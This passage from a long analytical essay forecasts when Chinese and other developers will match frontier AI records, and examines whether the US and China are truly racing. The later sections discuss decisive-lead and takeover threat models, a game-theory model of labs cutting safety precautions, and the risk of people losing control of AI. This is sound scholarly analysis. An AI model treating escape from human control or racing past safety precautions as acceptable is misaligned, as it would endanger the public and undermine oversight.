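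Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by 2023 and had rights to use its technology. In 2024, it hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up with its own large language model. Microsoft's first large model trained entirely in-house, MAI-1-preview, appeared in August 2025 and ranked well below the leaders. Kan and colleagues judged in July 2026 that Microsoft had failed to use its access to OpenAI's technology effectively.

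The most likely reason is that Microsoft didn't need its own frontier model. It could sell OpenAI's models to its customers, and its contract with OpenAI also barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence independently until the two companies renegotiated in October 2025. The restriction received little public attention at first, but observers knew about the partnership. From 2020, when Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology, they could have predicted that Microsoft would put less effort into a competing model.

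The prediction passes the hindsight test, but it only weakly supports the case-specific explanation. Amazon is in a similar position, since it has invested heavily in Anthropic and its own model was months behind at release. If access to a partner's model discourages several companies, as a nuclear ally discouraged states in Meyer's research, forecasters can apply it as a general factor without knowing each company's history. Google is a partial exception, since it has also invested in Anthropic but still competes at the frontier.

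### What the histories add to a forecast

OpenAI and DeepSeek provide the best evidence for the case-specific explanation. At both, early believers in large-scale AI acquired computing power before most rivals saw the need. A forecast based on their initial computing power would have missed OpenAI and probably underrated DeepSeek, but one updated as they bought chips would have been more accurate. Particular people therefore seem to matter most because they assemble inputs such as computing power, so the case-specific and technology explanations are partly complementary.

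Developers' histories were much less useful for predicting slumps. Llama 4's failure and xAI's idle chips set Meta and xAI back by months, but outsiders learned only afterwards how serious the problems were. These seven cases also overstate how often history matters, since most were included because they surprised people. A list of all developers would include many whose position was roughly what you would predict from their inputs.

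Kan and colleagues published forecasts on 9 July 2026 that show what informed observers expected without hindsight. They thought it very possible that Meta would overtake Google within six months, citing Meta's computing power, its new hires and the roughly 3,000 engineers it had assigned to create training tasks. Meta was ahead on the Intelligence Index by 2 September. But they also wrote that Google had "faded dramatically", and on 28 October Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Meta's growing inputs were a better basis for prediction than Google's few weak months.

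## Forecasting who will reach the next capability, and when

A forecast is worth making only if someone can check it later, so it needs a named capability, a developer or group of developers, and a range of dates. The best starting points are developers' inputs and how long followers have taken to catch up in the past. Government decisions and a developer's history matter mainly when they change the inputs.

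### Five steps to a forecast

1. Name the capability, its threshold and the arrival event. Nobody can check "frontier-level coding", but anyone can check "a score of 174 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, with hosted access".
2. List the developers with enough computing power, money and experienced staff to try, and estimate how fast each one's inputs are growing.
3. Start from past lags on the same measure.
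4. Adjust for channels that have opened or closed since then. A new open-weight model close to the frontier shortens the lag, while limits on rented chips or distillation lengthen it.
5. State a range with a probability, and identify the assumption that would move it most.

### The projection formula

The best score on the Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Suppose that a follower is G points behind, the leader gains a points a year and the follower gains b. After t years:

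gap = G + (a − b) × t

lag in months = 12 × gap / a

Dividing the gap in points by the leader's pace gives how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. If the leader gains 14 points a year, a follower 5 points behind is 12 × 5 / 14 ≈ 4.3 months behind. If the follower gains only 11 points a year, the gap after a year is 8 points, or about 6.9 months. The follower's figures are illustrative, although Kimi K3, at its release in July 2026, was also about 5 points behind Claude Fable 5.

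The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lag now | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example (5 points behind; leader gains 14, follower 11) | 4.3 months | 6.9 months |
| Follower gains 14 points a year | 4.3 months | 4.3 months |
| Follower gains 16 points a year | 4.3 months | 2.6 months |
| Follower is 2.5 points behind | 2.1 months | 4.7 months |
| Follower is 7.5 points behind | 6.4 months | 9.0 months |
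| Leader gains 13 points a year | 4.6 months | 6.5 months |
| Leader gains 18 points a year | 3.3 months | 8.0 months |

The starting gap matters as much as the growth rates, and it is hard to measure. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3 extends about 2.5 points either side of its score, so its lag could be anywhere from two months to more than six. The leader's pace is also uncertain. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put it at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. If the leader is faster, today's lag is shorter, because the leader covered the 5-point gap in less time, but next year's lag will be longer unless the follower speeds up.

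The follower's pace should come from its inputs. Fogelson and colleagues cite research suggesting that this kind of index rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If so, a follower that always has the same fraction of the leader's compute stays the same number of points behind. The leader's effective compute grows about 14-fold a year, by the estimate used earlier for the Chinese lag. A follower's pace is then roughly

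b = 14 × ln(growth of its effective compute) / ln 14

A pace of 11 points a year corresponds to eightfold annual growth. If better methods contribute a factor of 2.8 for everyone, the follower's training compute is growing almost threefold a year, while the leader's grows fivefold.

The formula estimates how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. Dividing the gap by the follower's pace predicts when the follower will reach the leader's present score. In the example, that takes 12 × 5 / 11 ≈ 5.5 months. The two answers can differ a lot in practice. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind the American frontier, but that Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview 11 months after its launch in April.

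### How long Chinese developers took to match each record

Epoch AI's scores up to August 2026 are detailed enough to measure this second kind of lag directly. The table lists every record set since September 2024 that a Chinese model had matched by August 2026.

| American record | Score | Release | First Chinese model to match it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 136.6 | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 months |
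| o1 | 142.7 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 7.2 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 3.8 months |
| o3 | 147.1 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 months |
| o3-pro | 147.5 | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 months |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 months |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 months |
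| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 months |

The median is about six and a half months. That is longer than the best estimate of the Chinese lag, five months, partly because a follower usually releases nothing for months and then passes several records at once, as Kimi K3 did. The median excludes the three newest records in the data, which no Chinese model had matched.

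Small changes in method move these figures. Epoch AI recalculates old scores as results come in, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 144.6 to 146.5 between two versions of the data, a difference equal to about seven weeks of frontier progress. The lag also depends on how a match is defined. Epoch AI's four-month figure for open-weight models treats a follower as having caught up if its score is not significantly lower than the leader's. It says the lag would be six months if the follower's score had to be higher.

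Lags from before September 2024 are a poor guide to future lags, because the frontier was then rising by only 6 points a year. At that pace, a 5-point gap equals a lag of ten months, compared with 4.3 months at the more recent pace. Chinese developers took 14 months to pass GPT-4, according to Epoch AI, and part of the reduction in lag since then comes from the leaders' faster pace rather than a smaller gap in points.

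### When AI does AI research

People did most of the research behind these lags. AI now does part of it, and that is the main reason past lags may mislead. The feedback would work in four steps:

1. A developer trains a better model and uses it internally before selling it.
2. The model writes code, runs experiments and prepares training tasks, so the developer tests more ideas each month.
3. Some of those ideas make the next model better or cheaper to train.
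4. The next model takes over more of the research, and the cycle speeds up.

A follower can run the same cycle, but with a weaker model and fewer chips for experiments.

There is evidence for the early steps. Anthropic reports in its research note "When AI Builds Itself" that its engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?*, by fasterplease, quotes this figure and describes a test by Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who now works at Anthropic. He gave an AI agent the code for Nanochat, his small language model, and the agent cut the model's training time by 18% without his help. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks there is a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its own successor with no human involvement.

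Leading developers can also use their models well before anyone else. scaling01 reports that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, although this may not have been the final version. The public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days later. During that time, most rivals could neither use the model for their own research nor distil it. If such a head start helps a developer build its next model sooner, and it holds that one back as well, its lead grows with each model.

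Faster progress by itself, however, widens the gap in capability but not the lag in time. A follower that goes through the same acceleration 4.3 months later is still 4.3 months behind. If the frontier rose by 28 points a year instead of 14, that lag would correspond to a gap of 10 points instead of 5.

The lag grows only if the follower speeds up less than the leader. Suppose AI raises the leader's pace by 50%, from 14 to 21 points a year, and the follower's by 20%, from 11 to 13.2. After a year, the capability gap is 12.8 points and the lag is 7.3 months. Without AI's help, the gap would be 8 points and the lag 6.9 months. The gap is 60% larger with AI's help, but someone tracking only the lag would barely notice the change.

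#### What could keep the gaps small

Writing code is only one part of research. If it took up 30% of a project's time and became eight times faster, the whole project would speed up by

1 / (0.7 + 0.3 / 8) ≈ 1.36

or 36%. The 30% is an assumption, but the result shows why eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress. Researchers still wait for experiments to run, and experiments need chips. This bottleneck slows everyone down, but it favours the developer with the most computing power, so it limits the acceleration more than it helps the follower catch up.

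Copying helps followers more, because confirming an idea takes far fewer experiments than finding it. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. They also cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they have much effect, which applies especially to new chips and data centres.

Followers may also have research tools nearly as good as the leader's. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level chip code that speeds up training and experiments, according to scaling01. American developers can buy access to one another's released models, subject to the seller's terms. The leader's private advantage in tools is therefore only the difference between its unreleased model and the best model its rivals can use.

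So far, the lags don't show leaders pulling away. Chinese developers matched the records of late 2025 and early 2026 slightly faster than those of mid-2025, even though AI was doing more of the leaders' research by then. Epoch AI's September trend predicted a best score of 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. Globaia shows a current record of 174, which Claude Fable 5.2 set on 9 November. A single result at the top of the interval could be the start of an acceleration or just an unusually good model. Several such records in a row, along with lags of more than nine months, would be much stronger evidence of compounding.

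Until then, forecasters can reasonably add a month or two to the lag for this effect and extend the later end of the range. Progress has sped up suddenly before. Epoch AI found that its index and some other measures accelerated when reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Extending the old trend from that month would have given a best score of about 143 for June 2026, but the actual best score was 162.

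### How earlier forecasts turned out

Average lag has been a good predictor of when Chinese models match American records. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, and six American records had no Chinese match yet. Adding seven months to each record's release date would have predicted the match to within about a month for five of them. The exception was o3, which was already overdue and took another month. This accuracy was partly luck, because Epoch AI's average is based on how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models had on each day, not on how long each record took to match.

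Many other claims relied on a percentage gap measured at one moment. In April 2026, Stanford University's AI Index said the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The Index's evidence included Anthropic's top model leading by just 2.7% in March. But on Epoch AI's index, the best American model was then 10 points ahead of the best Chinese one, or about nine months of progress at the frontier's usual pace.

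In July, Bloomberg Intelligence found that China's AI gap with the US had shrunk from 9% in May to 6% in June and questioned how long the American lead would last, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). At that rate, the gap would have closed in August, but American developers released stronger models. Because the gap shrinks or grows with each release, a forecast should cover at least one full cycle of releases from both countries.

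scaling01's forecasts from July show how much the choice of index matters. On the Intelligence Index, the trends had Moonshot overtaking Anthropic in February 2027 and China overtaking the United States late that year. On the Capabilities Index, the Chinese trend never caught up. scaling01 trusted the Capabilities Index more and suspected that American developers were holding back stronger models. That was a good call, since Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both appeared in September.

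The same analysis ranked Google behind Chinese developers and rated its trend as poor. Like Kan and colleagues, it gave more weight to a few weak months than to Google's inputs.

The opposite error is to treat national resources as if they were capability. Qian finds this error in many American claims that China is about to win. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, although people making such claims cite researchers returning to China. Leading Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do.

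Forecasters have also underestimated followers, as the three-year estimates from before ChatGPT showed. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* lists a prediction that an open alternative would surpass OpenAI's o1. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking did so in July 2025, seven months after o1's release. The list also includes a prediction that a Chinese developer would overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard. That has been harder to fulfil, with Kimi K3 reaching third place on the Intelligence Index. It is much safer to predict that a follower will surpass an existing model than that it will overtake the leader, because the leader keeps improving.

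### A forecast from December 2026

**The next record.** An American developer will almost certainly set the next record, probably between January and May 2027. Records came every 53 days on average between September 2024 and June 2026, but the next will probably take longer because Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 is so far above the trend since September 2024 that the trend line will not reach it until April 2027.

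It is harder to predict which developer will get there first. OpenAI set ten of the 13 records in Epoch AI's data up to August and had the most computing power at the end of 2025. Anthropic holds the current record, and its spending on computing is growing faster. A reasonable estimate is a 40% chance each for OpenAI and Anthropic, 15% for Google and 5% for all other developers combined. The lead changes too often to justify much more confidence in any one of them.

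**The first Chinese model to reach 174** would arrive between March and August 2027 if it trails by about four to nine months, as in the past. Projecting from Kimi K3 gives a later date. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, and the best Chinese score had risen by about 12 points a year since DeepSeek-R1. At that rate, a Chinese model would reach 174 in December 2027, and at 14 points a year it would do so in late September. The two estimates differ because Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record by so much in one step.

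The rental rule and better defences against distillation also suggest a later date than past lags do. Tom's Hardware reports that they could widen the lag to nine months. Money is a smaller obstacle than it was. According to CAISI (2026), Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, but by July 2026 investors valued the company at $65 billion, about ten times its value when it went public in January, and it plans to raise more money in Shanghai.

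This suggests an 80% range of May 2027 to January 2028, with a central estimate of September 2027. Moonshot is the most likely developer, but its chance is only about 40%. Of the six Chinese models that matched the ten records in the table, two came from Moonshot, two from Alibaba, one from DeepSeek, and one from Z.ai.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the index would change this forecast more than any other single number. Epoch AI's table ends in August, two months before the model's launch. If K3.1 Pro scored 165 and Chinese models then gained 14 points a year, the first would reach 174 in June 2027. If it scored 160, that would happen in October 2027.

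## Checking the claim that states are in a race

An American developer will probably set the next record, and a Chinese developer will probably match it some months later. That order alone doesn't show that their governments are racing, because companies that only wanted to sell the best model would arrive in the same order. Calling this a race between the United States and China, as many people would, combines four claims that each predict something different.

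| Claim | Prediction for states | Prediction for companies |
|---|---|---|
| The rivals want the same thing | Both governments put scarce money and chips into reaching the most capable AI first | Developers all train general-purpose models and compete for the same customers |
| There is a finish line | Governments agree on an achievement that would end the contest | One model ends the competition |
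| The first to cross gains a lasting advantage | A short lead grows or brings lasting power | The leader keeps first place |
| Each side speeds up when the other does | A rival's advance makes a government spend more on frontier AI | A rival's release makes developers spend more or release sooner |

### How the narrative spread

In 2017, China's government announced a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. The article draws on a 2026 study of how technology companies promoted the idea of a race, and one of the study's authors wrote it.

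Companies soon found the idea useful. In 2017, OpenAI's Sam Altman reportedly warned US intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could keep up. One of the officers eventually decided that the warning had been a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. In a presidential debate in late 2019, the candidate Andrew Yang spoke of "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now", as Foreign Policy (2019) recounts.

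In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The first broad chip controls followed in October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared, officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain a lasting advantage. The Trump administration was divided about AGI in 2025, and one White House adviser called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction". But the administration kept the language of a race, titling its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race".

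Many of the people who warned of a race stood to gain from one. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a congressional subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for this kind of argument, that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead.

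A warning can be true even if the people giving it have a motive to exaggerate, and Transformer accepts that some of those promoting the race narrative are sincere. A bigger weakness of the narrative is that people can use it to justify opposite policies. Anthropic cites competition with China in arguing for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia argues that America wins by selling its technology to the world.

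### The critics

An early academic critique, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), warned that both the talk of a race and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could make conflict more likely. It also accepted that the talk reflected real changes, such as companies competing for scarce researchers and China announcing ambitious goals.

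By 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh had become more critical. Rendall and colleagues quote his argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim concerns superintelligence and lasting dominance, so China's 2017 goal of leading in AI does not refute it. The two countries were competing, but the idea that the competition had a decisive end came mostly from Americans.

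Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, objected to the term "arms race" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more rival states to increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Normal growth is 4 to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and can reach 25%. Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1% and described an "adoption competition" among armed forces to learn to use AI.

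Military AI spending can grow quickly and still fail Wallace's test. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's AI budget request, a narrower measure than Scharre's, rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is growth of 31% a year, but the amounts are far too small to make total military spending grow abnormally fast.

The spending that does resemble an arms race is commercial. The $650 billion that four American companies announced for AI in 2026 is close to the Pentagon's budget in 2020. Most of it pays for data centres that serve customers, so it is evidence of a race between companies but gives little evidence about whether armed forces are racing.

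### Do the rivals want the same thing?

The leading AI companies are in a race. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all train general-purpose models, sell them to many of the same customers and hire from the same small group of researchers. Several Chinese founders also say they want AGI, but they have much less money. Transformer reports that Z.ai raised around $2 billion through its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

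The two governments' aims overlap less. Beijing has so far put wide use of AI and self-reliance ahead of AGI, and American officials have disagreed among themselves about what winning means. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined it as the world running on American technology, which the United States could achieve without having the best model.

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the United States and China are in several contests, over the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, the technologies and standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one doesn't automatically bring a lead in the others. He expects an "asymmetric" form of bipolarity, in which American companies keep the best models while Chinese companies spread cheaper models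 and put AI into more machines.

Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, accepts that the two superpowers are in a race but not that other states are. Other states can get AI that is good enough for their strategic needs without training a frontier model, because open-weight models keep catching up with the frontier within months. He thinks many of them waste effort on a contest they can't win, when they could be choosing whom to depend on and on what terms.

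### Is there a finish line?

The AI Action Plan compares AI to the space race, which had an obvious end, the Moon landing. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, reply that AI has no such endpoint, since military and commercial capabilities keep accumulating. Observers also disagree on what to measure. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* lists deployed military systems, research spending, manufacturing and business adoption as possible measures, and warns that a careful choice of measures can support almost any story.

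Competition between companies has no finish line so far either. A company can win a contract or top a ranking, but its rivals release new models and customers can switch. For example, OpenAI roughly matched Claude Fable 5.2's November 2026 record about a week later.

There could still be a finish line further ahead, but only if a lead can become permanent. If some level of AI gave its owner a permanent advantage, reaching that level first would end the contest, even if nobody knew beforehand exactly where it was.

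### Could a short lead be decisive?

According to the dominance doctrine, AI will take over AI research and the leader's advantage will keep growing. Amadori and colleagues list weapons and defences that might follow, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or missile defences that can stop a nuclear attack. The leader could then easily disarm its rivals, or threaten to, and shut down their AI programmes.

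Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that if progress became fast enough, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Once it was clear that the United States would win, he wanted it to offer China a deal rather than attack it. Both sides would accept limits on the spread of dangerous AI, China would share the benefits of superintelligence, and the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs. Aschenbrenner also thought that a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because the leader could use some of that time for extra safety work.

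A lead of a few months could matter if AI greatly speeds up technological progress. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast that AI could produce a century of progress in a decade, or ten times the normal pace. At that pace, China's current five-month lag would equal roughly 50 months of normal progress, or about four years. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the critics, considers it plausible that a leader could at some point make its advantage permanent.

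But the United States was also the only nuclear power for four years, and that monopoly did not give it lasting dominance over the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner's defenders could reply that the United States had few bombs at first and that a lead in AI would keep growing. The argument therefore depends on the lead growing, and recent lags don't yet show that it is.

A growing lead is also unlikely to let a country disarm its rivals. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker. Arbel and Tokson point out that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, so cyberattacks could not easily disable them. They also argue that a leader could make its advantage permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening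 it with annihilation. Few American politicians who talk about winning the race say they want to do any of these things.

In an early pitch to investors, which Amadori and colleagues quote, Anthropic made the more testable prediction that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up" afterwards. The next few model generations will test this fully, but Meta's recovery during 2026 already counts against it.

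Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead because followers can't easily copy their factories and manufacturing skill. AI models spread much faster, but the chips they run on are hard to copy for the same reason, so a lasting lead in chips is more likely than a lasting lead in models. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that the United States will produce about 6.9 million advanced AI chips in 2026, measured in units of Nvidia's B300, and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. Feith argues that this advantage will last only if American policy protects it.

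American officials often make a more modest claim, that whoever leads in AI will set global standards and gain economic and military power. Some historical evidence supports this. Scharre notes that Europe, China and India had roughly similar shares of world manufacturing in 1790, but by 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%. However, that change took a century and depended on how widely countries used new technology, which is consistent with Ding's argument. Getting each new model a few months late is a much smaller handicap than failing to industrialise.

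Among companies, the leader has changed often, but the group at the top has been more stable. Arbel and Tokson argue that customers have little reason to stay with one developer, because an AI model becomes only slightly more valuable to each user as more people use it. However, revenue pays for more chips, so an early success can help a company stay among the leaders even if it loses first place.

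### Does each side speed up when the other does?

Companies clearly respond to one another. When DeepSeek released R1, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done it. But it is harder to show that rivalry sped up the whole field. Progress accelerated when reasoning models arrived, but a better method would have done that even without rivalry.

Governments have mostly responded by trying to slow each other down or to protect themselves. The United States restricted China's access to chips, and China put more effort into making its own. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls the pattern a "snowball effect" and warns that China could retaliate elsewhere, including over Taiwan. This escalation hasn't yet led either government to start a crash programme for frontier AI.

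Some American and Chinese decisions suggest that the two states are not racing. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* cites the approval of H200 sales to China as evidence that American aims are inconsistent, and Beijing has limited imports of the chips. The Hoover Institution (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between about five companies and one between the superpowers. So far, the evidence for the race between companies is much better.

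### A model of trading safety for speed

Even if only companies are racing, competition could lead them to take dangerous risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this problem. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
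- The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions cost speed.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's works, and 0 after a disaster.

Enmity is written as e, where a team at e = 0 doesn't care who wins and a team at e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than skipping precautions.

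Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. But the team wins 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

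s = μ / (en)

or s = 1 if this exceeds 1. If everyone knows every team's capability, the best team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the second-best:

s = Δ / e

again up to a maximum of 1. A leader with a close rival therefore takes few precautions. The model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Importance of skill μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
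|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Disaster is more likely when there is more enmity between teams or when skill matters less. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Surprisingly, the risk also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. Today's developers publish scores and test one another's models, so their situation is closest to the last column.

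Nobody can measure e or μ for real developers, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that there is a single prize, that every precaution slows a team down, and that teams choose their safety level once. If there is no finish line, a team loses less by coming second, which has the same effect as lowering e. Abiri disputes that safety always slows teams down, arguing that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment.

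The model partly supports Aschenbrenner, since a leader takes more precautions when its lead is bigger. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that the American government would use a lead this way, because it has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would follow human intentions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

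Armed forces have skipped tests under time pressure. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline, so competition with a foreign rival isn't the only reason people skip tests.

### Can talk of a race start one?

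In the model, talk of a race would do harm by raising e. People who believe that a rival's success would mean permanent subjection have a reason to accept almost any risk to prevent it. With two teams, skill at 2 and all capabilities known, raising e from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 23% to 42%, with no change in the technology.

Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race to superintelligence if the narrative of a race takes hold. They argue that if the United States provokes such a race, it could lose, the rivalry could lead to war, or people could lose control of the AI. They recommend that the United States share safety research with China, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

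There is some evidence that the race narrative already affects debate in China. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai complained about the opening line of the American AI Action Plan, which declares a race for "global dominance". The participant said the line made it very hard to argue for safety measures in China. This is one person's account, and American chip controls have probably influenced Beijing more than talk of a race has.

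Fear of a rival's weapon has led states to build their own. Scharre notes that Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French research on poison gas. Both sides then suffered from the gas, and neither gained much from it.

The wartime fear of a German atomic bomb is a closer comparison. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that such research could lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Germany had excellent physicists and a head start, so the fear was reasonable.

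By 1942, however, the German army had concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and Germany kept only a small research programme. The United States expanded its effort into the Manhattan Project that same year, so for most of the project the Americans were racing a country that was no longer trying to build a bomb for the war. The United States eventually spent about $2 billion, roughly a thousand times as much as Germany.

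In late 1944, an Allied intelligence team found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but almost all of his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. Stalin then ordered a full-scale Soviet programme. The secrecy meant to keep information from Germany had also helped alert the Soviet Union. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on splitting uranium.

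Defenders of the race narrative can fairly reply that the United States was still right to pursue the atomic bomb. In 1942 nobody in Washington could have ruled out that Germany would continue its own programme, and the result could have been catastrophic if it had done so alone. The same reasoning supports some precautions against a Chinese crash programme today.

But the American government now has far better information about its rival. Chinese developers publish their models and many of their methods, outsiders can estimate how many chips China has, and pooling those chips in one programme would be hard to hide completely. The United States can therefore prepare for a Chinese crash programme and watch for signs of one without acting as if it had already begun.
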